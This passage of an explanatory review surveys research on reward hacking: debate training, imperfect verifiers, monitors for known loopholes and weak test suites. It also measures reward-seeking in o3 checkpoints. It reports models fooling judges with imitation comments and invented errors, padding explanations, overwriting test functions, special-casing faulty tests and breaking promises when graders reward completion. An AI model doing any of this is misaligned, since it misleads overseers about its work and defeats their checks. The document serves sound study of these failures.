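The judge gives eight independent verdicts on each debate. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is the remaining share, so six favourable verdicts give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic also loses reward for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Both players can reason privately before they write. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded the solver directly for being right.

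Without a critic, accuracy on validation problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The run rewarded for correct answers peaked at 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between that run and the one without a critic. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and whether the answers were correct fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

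The solvers trained alone had learned to write for the judge, asserting their confidence, taking unjustified shortcuts and inserting comments that imitated the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Solvers trained with a critic still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but they did not learn to insert the imitation comments.

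Debate's higher peak is less certain than its lasting accuracy. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The comparison pools three runs without a critic and four with one. Debate training also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower learning could explain part of the delay in hacking.

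Lasting accuracy matters most when developers have no correct answers to check against, because they can't tell when to stop training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, suggest that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. In debate, the judge is fixed, but the reward for a given answer can change because it also depends on a critic that is still learning. Preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic, but the claim about all fixed rewards remains a hypothesis.

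A policy may learn to fool a judge more easily than it learns mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues used only 20% of the training problems, the policy rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. The policy trained against the judge had a smaller gap in reward between the two sets. One explanation is that a single trick for fooling a judge can work on more problems than a single mathematical skill.

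Two other changes failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, and making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. Prompting solvers to give wrong answers had little lasting effect. They gradually returned to solving the problems and reached a similar peak, with or without a critic.

### Why the critic stopped improving

The critic's reward levelled off fairly early, but the critic may still have been learning, because its reward also depended on an improving solver. To check, Kenton and colleagues paired solvers and critics from different stages of training. Critics improved for roughly the first 25% of training and solvers for about the first 40%, which is also when accuracy levelled off.

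To find out whether the critic could do better, they froze the solver and trained the critic with the correct answers available. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. It therefore had more trouble convincing the judge than recognising mistakes, possibly because the judge's verdicts are too noisy or too hard to change.

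The critic also learned to win without being right. It was prompted to confirm correct solutions and often did so early in training, but its reward was highest when the judge rejected the solution, and by late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold text and capital letters for emphasis. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic exploited the judge's preference for length by writing long critiques. It won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens by default, and a word limit that prevents it may also leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

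Brown-Cohen and Kenton tolerate some dishonesty from the critic because developers keep only the solver's first answer when they deploy the model. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. Tolerating dishonesty works only if false critiques don't stop the solver from learning to answer correctly.

A weaker judge made the critic's bluffs more effective. Kenton and colleagues prevented the judge from reasoning and limited its verdicts to under 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and errors, and the judge often accepted them. Debate still performed better than training without a critic, and letting the solver reply to the critique raised accuracy further, close to that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. With the stronger judge, replies did not help. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which tested debates without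 training the debaters, also found no benefit from replies.

Debate needed more training steps than the single-player method to reach its peak. The solver and critic may also interfere with each other's learning because they share weights, and separate weights would double the memory. Mathematics may be an unusually favourable test, since a critic can point to a definite error. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive ones on subjective tasks. Developers have no answer key for these tasks and need a judge most there.

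## Automatic verifiers with measured errors

Some tasks don't need a judge because a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with a known solution or running code against unit tests. Such a program is called a verifier, and training on its results is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A verifier isn't affected by flattery, but it can still accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Experiments published in 2026 measured these errors and trained policies on rewards that contained them, in one case on a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly.

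### How verdicts become training signals

For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers and the verifier gives each one a reward r, usually 1 or 0. Training then computes the answer's advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the accepted answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the rejected ones have an advantage of −0.58. If it accepts all eight, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

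Random errors do surprisingly little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on short Python problems and sometimes reversed all the verdicts in a group. A reversal changes each advantage A to −A, so if reversals happen with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p)A. At 20% noise, the average advantage keeps its sign and 60% of its size. At noise rates up to 20%, the average test score late in training was within one percentage point of the noise-free score, although the statistical uncertainty allows for a loss of nearly three points at 20%. Performance dropped substantially at 40%.

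Plesner and colleagues redrew these errors each time a prompt came up, and point out that a real verifier can have persistent blind spots. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such blind spots in a verifier for sums of decimal numbers. With a correct verifier, the policies' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

Wrongly rejecting correct answers mostly delayed learning. Even when the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, one policy learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the verifier accepted any number close to the right one, it was accepting almost every answer by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off early. Accepting every answer that contained the word "Certainly" had a similar result. Accepting every answer that contained "python" made accuracy fall almost to zero,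 because the policy began writing code with made-up output instead of working through the sum.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how good the answers containing each pattern were at the start of training. When a pattern was common at the start, rewarding it led to collapse if the answers containing it were worse than average, but accuracy levelled off if they were better than average. Rare patterns found in bad answers tended to disappear during training, because the policy seldom produced them and the correct part of the reward discouraged them.

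The verifier's overall error rate poorly predicted how well the trained policies performed. In one test, the researchers halved the range of wrong numbers the verifier accepted, so that it accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. The verifier made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the policies ended up worse.

### A task with an exact true reward

An arithmetic verifier checks only the final answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) described a task where a program can also score the reasons behind an answer. In this task, a list of access rules determines whether to allow or block an AI agent's request to use a tool. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the login level and the number of earlier violations. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can work out the decision for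 every one.

The policy sees a request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. A minimal reason is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, and from which nothing can be removed. The program lists every minimal reason for a decision and compares them with the features the explanation cites:

- Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason.
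- Recall is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites, taking whichever minimal reason gives the highest share.
- Faithfulness is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The true reward is faithfulness minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. Suppose three features determine a decision, and the explanation cites all three plus five irrelevant ones. Recall is 1 but precision is 3/8, so faithfulness is 0.55.

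Besides this exact verifier, Arunkumar and colleagues built seven kinds of flawed verifier:

- An outcome-only check rewards the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- A sufficiency check rewards cited features for settling the decision, however many there are.
- A recall-only check measures recall and ignores precision.
- A noisy check randomly changes whether each feature counts as cited.
- A coarse check can't tell certain related features apart.
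- An outdated check uses a copy of the rules with one rule missing.
- A language-model judge, Claude Haiku, picks out the cited features in place of the program.

### Auditing a verifier before training

The researchers audited the verifiers before training any policy. They wrote test explanations with known citations, some faithful, some incomplete, some padded with every feature and some wrong. They measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half an error. They also recorded whether it scored explanations too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

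The outcome-only check had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance, because faithful and unfaithful explanations usually state the same correct decision. The sufficiency check had an error of 0.208 because it can't detect padding.

A later audit used the same access rules as training and also covered the language-model judge. The table combines the audit's results with those of the original training runs. Each run trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps, from a starting faithfulness of 0.731. Paired figures come from two runs. The faithfulness figures come from 96 requests under rules the policy had not seen in training.

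| Verifier used as reward | Selection error | Average scoring error | Final faithfulness | Steps with no learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | 0.21 | +0.19 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall-only | 0.19 | +0.05 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome-only | 0.45 | +0.16 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
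| Noise, 30% | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Coarse | 0.04 | +0.02 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Outdated | 0.07 | −0.08 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language-model judge | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.865 | 26 |

### What training did with each error

With the exact reward, faithfulness rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. With the sufficiency check, the verifier's score was 0.940 at the end of the first run, but faithfulness had fallen to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with extra features. The average number cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations also became shorter, so a developer who watched only for longer answers would have missed the problem.

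The outcome-only check failed differently, because nearly every explanation stated the right decision and all eight in a group usually received the same reward. The policy had no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps, and its faithfulness drifted down slightly.

With 5% noise in the verifier, the policy did almost as well as with the exact reward, but with 15% and 30% noise it ended below its starting point. These rates apply to each feature, so 15% noise changes at least one of the ten features in about 80% of explanations. The noisy verifiers also scored the policies too low, so a developer would have had some warning. Under an earlier training recipe that didn't limit the size of updates, faithfulness with 15% noise fell to 0.083, though the researchers measured this on only eight requests.

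Errors that mostly preserved the ranking of explanations did little or no harm. One missing rule can change the decision for 10% of possible requests, yet policies trained with outdated rules did about as well as those trained with the exact reward. Training compares explanations of the same request, so a score that is too low for all of them makes little difference. The language-model judge also did no harm, though that result comes from a single run.

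### Why optimistic errors within reach matter most

Arunkumar and colleagues found that the loss of faithfulness, compared with training on the exact reward, roughly followed a simple formula:

loss ≈ b × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

The coefficient b was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so a ranking mistake that reached the policy caused about 2.3 times as much loss when the verifier was optimistic. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, close to the actual loss of 0.20. The researchers fitted the formula to these 13 runs afterwards, so the close match is not a successful prediction.

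An optimistic mistake can reinforce a particular bad behaviour. The policy already cited five or six features, so it only had to add a few more to pad an explanation, and each padded explanation that won a higher reward made further padding more likely. A pessimistic mistake lowers the reward for good explanations, which wastes part of the training signal but doesn't usually reinforce one particular bad behaviour. An optimistic mistake also matters little if the policy almost never writes the answer it rewards, as with the rare patterns in the arithmetic experiments.

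Optimism alone did not determine the damage. The coarse check was slightly optimistic, but it seldom changed the ranking and did little damage. Pessimistic noise of 30% did as much damage as the sufficiency check, because its selection error was much higher and it affected every step. The researchers advise preferring a pessimistic verifier when no accurate one is available, but this is sensible only if the pessimistic verifier does not make ranking errors too often.

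### What a second implementation confirmed

The researchers repeated the experiment with different software, two models and several training settings. The sufficiency check lowered faithfulness in all ten new comparisons, and by more than two standard errors in seven. It overstated faithfulness every time, and the policy trained with it always cited more features than one trained on the exact reward. The recall-only check did more damage than the sufficiency check under the same settings.

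The sufficiency check did less damage in the new runs (0.017 to 0.096) than in the original ones (0.218). The researchers found that neither the number of trainable weights nor the numerical precision explained the gap. A weaker policy seemed less able to exploit the flaw. When they gave one model more preparatory training, the damage rose from 0.017, which could be chance, to 0.087. Optimistic errors again did more damage than pessimistic ones, by a factor of 3.2, but the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

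They also tested the original policies on real access rules from public software projects. The policy trained on the sufficiency check still padded its explanations, yet it had the highest combined score of any policy tested. Citing nearly everything happened to score well under these rules, so the problem showed only in the separate figures for precision and recall.

### When more accepted answers means fewer correct ones

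Most tasks have no exact verifier to reveal what is happening. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this situation for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Then

correct answers = p(1 − q)

The reward depends only on p, so it can rise while correctness falls, as in this invented example:

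| | Accepted (p) | Wrong share of accepted (q) | Correct | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 54% | 6% |
| After training | 90% | 50% | 45% | 45% |

The reward has risen by half, but the policy now gives fewer correct answers. Correctness falls whenever the increase in the share of accepted answers that are wrong outweighs the rise in acceptance.

It isn't obvious why the wrong share should grow. A wrong answer that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so in the exact solution for KL-penalised training given earlier, both kinds of answer to a prompt become more likely by the same factor and q stays the same for that prompt. But real training changes the policy's weights step by step, and different answers share those weights, so the two kinds may not become more likely by the same factor.

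Let c, w and n be the average directions in which the weights must move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers more likely. Moya and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of training with very small, exact steps, q grows when

(w − c)·(c − n) + q × |w − c|² > 0

They call the first term leakage. It is positive when a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. In programming, for example, correct code handles the tested inputs better than rejected code, and code written only for the tests focuses on those inputs even more. The second term, hack bias, grows with q, because wrongly accepted answers contribute more to each update when they are more common.

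In the simplest case, the policy has a separate weight for each kind of answer. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the wrong share grows only if it is already above one half. A rise from 10% to 50%, as in the example, can happen only if answers share weights in an unfavourable way. In one of the researchers' simulations, correctness rose throughout when the wrong share started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when it started at 50%.

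### Why the training record can't expose wrong answers

Moya and colleagues prove that developers cannot, in general, detect the problem from training logs, even with a complete record of prompts, answers, verdicts and weight updates. Suppose the verifier gives the same verdicts in two worlds, but every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training proceeds identically in both and produces the same records, so any alarm based on those records alone must go off equally often in both.

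Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't show which ones, because the record fits many different assignments of right and wrong. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also risking correct ones. An adjustment that reduces wrong answers under one assignment would reduce correct answers if the two were switched.

The proof still allows people to detect accepted errors in practice. A programmer who reads the code may see that it is wrong, but only by using knowledge about correctness that the verifier did not supply.

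### Correcting the policy with audits

An audit provides this knowledge by checking whether an accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to find a change to the weights that makes the audited wrong answers less likely. They then remove the part of this change that would affect the acceptance rate. Because the acceptance rate stays the same, any probability that accepted wrong answers lose goes to accepted correct ones. In the example above, cutting accepted wrong answers from 45% to 20% while acceptance stays at 90% would raise accepted correct answers from 45% to 70%.

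The guarantee requires that the correction be stronger than the pressure towards wrong answers, that the audits cover every wrong answer the policy gives, and that the verifier accept all correct answers. To test the method under less ideal conditions, the researchers trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the others wrong.

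After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the policy's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer during training raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a randomly chosen quarter raised it to 95.2%. Auditing a quarter worked so well partly because the wrong answers were very similar, so correcting some made the policy less likely to give the others. More varied errors would probably require more audits.

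Egashira and colleagues obtained a similar benefit by sometimes replacing the flawed verifier with an exact one. Using the exact verifier in one step out of ten was usually enough to keep accuracy from levelling off early. Where the flaw caused a collapse, they needed it in every second step. The policies usually kept the pattern that the flawed verifier rewarded but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

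### Closing or policing a known loophole

*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark from a project that Neel Nanda and Josh Engels advised, compares ways of dealing with a loophole that the developers know about. A 4-billion-parameter policy solves LeetCode programming problems and earns a reward for passing the tests. A deliberate flaw in the environment lets a submitted program replace the function that runs the tests.

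Before training, the policy tried this loophole in 0.09% of its answers. In every training run without a countermeasure, it discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, and the resulting policies used it to pass with incorrect code in 79% of test answers. When the researchers made the reward harder to fool by closing the loophole and trained in the same way, the rate was about 0%, and the policy still became better at programming.

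Developers can't close a loophole they haven't found, so the researchers also tried leaving it open and using a monitor to flag suspected hacks. Training then either penalized the flagged answers or discarded them. With a perfectly accurate monitor, the penalty reduced hacking to about 0%. Discarding answers reduced it to 0.9%, an early sign that a policy can learn to cheat even from correct labels. Both methods produced models that programmed better than those trained with the loophole closed, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

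Imperfect monitors gave less predictable results. One of the three runs that used a penalty and a simulated 90%-accurate monitor still learned to hack. To see how this can happen, suppose passing earns 1 point, a flag subtracts 1 point, and the monitor is wrong 10% of the time. A hack then earns 0.1 points on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability s earns s − 0.1 on average, because the monitor sometimes flags honest answers too. Hacking therefore earns more on any problem that the policy solves less than 20% of the time.

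Most runs ended with either no hacking or a hacking rate of 40% to 60%, so three runs per condition are too few for firm comparisons. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a follow-up with ten runs per condition, found that penalties from realistic monitors mostly failed, while simulated monitors with random errors and similar or lower accuracy did as well or better.

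The benchmark also tested inoculation prompting, which tells the policy during training that exploiting the environment is acceptable and drops this instruction afterwards. The protection was incomplete and varied widely between runs. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which used a different task, found that prompting suppressed hacking faster than penalties did, but only penalties and cleaner starting data preserved performance on the real task. All of these methods needed some information about which answers were hacks.

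### Test suites that accept wrong code

In ordinary coding environments, the verifier's flaws are accidental. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes two ways incorrect code gets rewarded. The tests may cover too little to catch an error, or an agent may game the evaluation, for instance by finding the official solution online.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often code can pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified without fixing the bug. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bug reports with tests for the repair. Rajan asked a language model to write such code, then ran it beside the correct repair to compare their behavior. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, code that behaved differently from the correct repair passed the tests in 22.4% of 49 tasks. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average was 57.8%. The tests were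 the same, so these rates depend on the attacker as well as the tests.

Different behaviour isn't always wrong, because a bug report can leave the correct behaviour unspecified for some inputs. On inputs the report described, the rates were 8.2% and 21.8%.

Such errors have also reached training data. Rajan examined 873 repairs from the data used to train an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct repair on a case described in the bug report. A language-model review judged 6.9% of the repairs to be wrong, and other reviews gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%. No person checked these judgements. One of the wrong repairs removed security checks from a login system.

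Adding tests can also cause correct code to be rejected. Rajan found that 61.9% of the new tests written by a language model failed on the correct repair. In one problem from *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra tests cut the pass rate of wrong programs from 20.28% to 3.00%, but also cut the pass rate of correct programs from 100% to 80.52%. An audit in *Arctic-SWE* (2026) rejected 30.0% of test suites for accepting wrong code and 17.6% for refusing correct code. Running each new test on a known correct program catches many of these mistakes, but it misses tests that accept that program and refuse other valid solutions.

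### Whether better tests made better programmers

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested the strong form of the principle by training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 250 short Python problems. Training used either the original tests, about three per problem, or a separate set of about 105 per problem. Everything else was the same, and each version had five runs of 400 steps.

The larger test set measured the policy's success more accurately than the original tests, which overstated it by 8.37 percentage points. But training with the larger set hardly improved the policy. On new problems, it scored only 0.20 points higher than the policy trained with the original tests, and the statistical upper limit on this lead was 0.75 points. Two other small models also showed no large difference.

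About half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real errors, and the rest failed the larger test set for other reasons, such as faulty tests. The share of wrongly rewarded programs was stable in the terms of Moya's analysis, since it was already at its long-run level in the first steps and did not grow. The untrained model made the same mistakes, so training seems to have kept existing errors without teaching the policy to look for weak tests. The result might differ with larger policies or longer training. Rajan notes that *Arctic-SWE* reports gains from training on strengthened tests.

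Zhang could also predict where the errors would occur. Before training, he sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of wrongly rewarded code during training. Developers can therefore find the weakest tests with little compute, although the count doesn't measure how much harm those tests will do.

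### Whether added checks can keep up

On a sceptical view, each added check makes hacking harder but doesn't rule it out. A verifier combined with a monitor and a judge is still a single proxy reward, and training still moves the policy toward the combination's mistakes. Longer tasks give the policy more ways to exploit those mistakes, and stronger policies search for them more effectively. Developers can't list every unwanted solution in advance, and new information about what they want comes mainly from people, who supply it slowly.

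Rajan's results support part of this argument, since a stronger attacker found flaws in more than twice as many tasks as a weaker one, even though the tests were the same. But making flaws harder to exploit can be enough to stop a particular policy from cheating. Rajan cites another project in which repeated rounds of attack and repair cut Claude Opus 5's success rate at cheating on a set of command-line tasks from 69.9% to 12.1%. Whether the remaining flaws matter in training depends on how often a policy finds them and how the reward for using them compares with the reward for honest work.

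## Correct rewards that still produced cheating or grader-pleasing

Most of the hacking described so far began with a mistake in the reward. Such mistakes are probably not the only cause, since a small amount of cheating remained even with a perfectly accurate monitor in *Steering RL Training*. A reward scores the answer a policy gives, but different reasoning can lead to the same answer, so training can strengthen reasoning that nobody meant to reward.

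### Cheating learned from honest answers

In 2025, researchers produced a stronger version of this effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on coding problems. Each prompt included test cases, one of which was wrong. One prompt asked for the smallest of three numbers but included a test that expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails that test, but the model can cheat by writing a program that checks for those three numbers and returns 20.

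The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests "even if you must special-case your solution", and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. It cheated in 28% of its answers.
2. They sampled ten answers per problem and used a language-model judge to select honest ones. After they had removed any remaining cheating, they had 146 examples, each with the model's reasoning and its program.
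3. They deleted the instruction that encouraged cheating.
4. They fine-tuned the model on what was left.

After fine-tuning, the model cheated significantly more often than before on new problems from the same source, even though every training example ended in an honest program. When the researchers left the instruction in place during fine-tuning, the model cheated less than before.

Fine-tuning on honest answers without the instruction to cheat raised cheating nearly as much as ordinary fine-tuning on cheating answers alone. This result is less striking because the ordinary version kept the instruction in the prompts, so the model could learn to cheat when told to and had less reason to cheat unprompted.

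With so few examples, the researchers could check many by hand. They also searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test" and looked more closely at examples containing them. They found and removed two or three cheating programs that the judge had missed. The effect had first appeared in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model picked either an honest program or a cheating one, so no judge was needed to tell them apart.

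The labels were perfect only for identifying cheating, so the filter kept honest programs that weren't necessarily correct. The researchers published ten randomly chosen examples, including a program that is supposed to count the swaps needed to sort a list of zeros and ones. It returns 0 for the list 1, 0, which needs one swap. This looks like an ordinary bug rather than cheating.

### Reinforced reasoning or contaminated data

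The researchers think fine-tuning reinforced the reasoning as well as the program. In half of the 146 examples, the model mentioned the test cases. It stated an intention to pass them in 32% and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the model noticed that the tests for a maximum function seemed to require the first number, considered returning it, and then wrote a correct program. The program was correctly labeled, but the example also taught the model to consider following a faulty test.

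Reinforcement learning has the same property. The advantage of an answer multiplies the update for every token in it, so rewarding the program also makes the sentences before it more likely.

The results on other models fit this explanation. When the researchers fine-tuned other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers, cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated often to begin with. A hypothetical example shows how both can happen. Suppose one model considers cheating on 10% of problems and goes through with it half the time, so it cheats on 5% of problems. After fine-tuning, it considers cheating on 50% of problems but goes through with it only 20% of the time, so its cheating rate doubles to 10%. Another model already considers cheating on 90% of problems and goes through with it 60% of the time. If fine-tuning only lowers that 60% to 20%, its cheating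 rate falls from 54% to 18%.

The transfer also helps rule out subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text whose visible content has little to do with it. The researchers expected subliminal learning to disappear when the text came from a different base model, but for every model they tried, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. They say subliminal learning may have contributed to the increase in GPT-4o-mini, where it was largest.

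The model wrote every answer under an instruction to cheat, and fine-tuning a model on such answers without the instruction is a known way to make it act as if the instruction were still there. A sceptic can therefore object that the experiment shows that an instruction's effect can persist after filtering, but provides little evidence about rewards. This objection is compatible with the explanation that the reasoning in the answers caused the result, since the instruction could have had its effect through the reasoning it produced. Fine-tuning on the programs alone would show whether the reasoning was necessary. The researchers agreed that this test would be valuable but did not include it.

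Developers don't normally ask a model to cheat and then delete the request, and the researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. The experiment better supports a narrower claim, that filtering on outcomes can let through habits of thought that lead to bad outcomes.

### Measuring reward-seeking

A policy can also learn reward-seeking, which means acting on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against what users or developers want. Reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A policy that has learned to mark every difficult test as "skip" is hacking its reward, but it may have no beliefs about the grader. A reward-seeking policy may behave well as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

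*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The researchers asked a model for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained what looked like a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

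Models don't always write such reasoning down, and they may distrust a prompt's claims about a grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic news articles, academic papers and textbooks, all written as though a certain claim were true.

Changing one belief isn't enough to measure reward-seeking. Suppose a model reads that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and begins to write more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions, or reading about them may simply have made it more likely to write them. So the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each model on opposed sets of documents. In one set, the grader rewards comprehensions while another authority (the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation) favors ordinary loops.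 The other set swaps the two styles.

For a feature f, such as comprehensions, the measure is

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the authority opposes it − rate of f when the grader opposes f and the authority prefers it

If the model uses comprehensions 80% of the time in the first copy and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 percentage points. If it has an independent tendency to use comprehensions and does so 80% of the time in both copies, the gap is zero. If it follows the other authority, the gap is negative.

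### What happened as o3 trained

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed only at capabilities, and the checkpoints had no safety training. On three features of coding style, the average grader gap trended upward from early to late checkpoints. The gap stayed small and fairly flat when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to whatever the documents said.

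The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. One set of documents describes a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other set swaps what the grader and the leadership want. The table uses figures from Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

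| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An evaluator who saw only the third column would conclude that training had made the model more honest. A second test, in which the model faces a penalty unless it falsifies regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

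Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. Its average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a hacking version of Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that hacking was less deeply ingrained in this model. The researchers also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model sided most with the authority it had learned to please.

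These checks used only coding style, so they support the honesty results less directly. The unmodified model's 33-point gap also shows that a model can side with the grader to some extent without being deliberately trained to hack.

### Why a correct reward may not prevent it

Højmark and colleagues do not claim that every reward in o3's training was correct. But in March 2026, OpenAI reported that successful reward hacking had remained very rare, as far as researchers could observe, during the same kind of capabilities training. Over that period, the model reasoned more and more about how its tasks were graded and who might be watching. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which it wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, which also occurred in a test where reasoning length hardly changed.

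Predicting what the grader will reward helps a policy score well whether the grader is right or wrong. If the grader is right on every training task, a policy whose goal is to do the task well and one whose goal is a high score can give the same answers and earn the same rewards, so training would not favor the first. The two policies behave differently only when the grader is wrong, absent or different from the one used in training. Removing errors from a reward therefore removes opportunities to hack it, but also removes the cases that would distinguish the two policies.

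In Anthropic's 2025 hidden-objectives experiment, researchers taught a model about the biases of reward models and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit. Even a long list of known biases would not have covered everything such a model could try.

Training a model to cheat on some tasks can also make it cheat more on others. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to hack low-stakes tasks raised its rate of successful hacking on tasks involving serious harms from 28% to 78%. Fine-tuning it only on tasks without oversight also raised its hacking rate, from 23% to 50%, on tasks where success required evading oversight. All the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, which probably made it easier for the hacking to generalise.

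### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, several outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) has the subtitle "The end of reward hacking?" The figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of public tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table shows the rates from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

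| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

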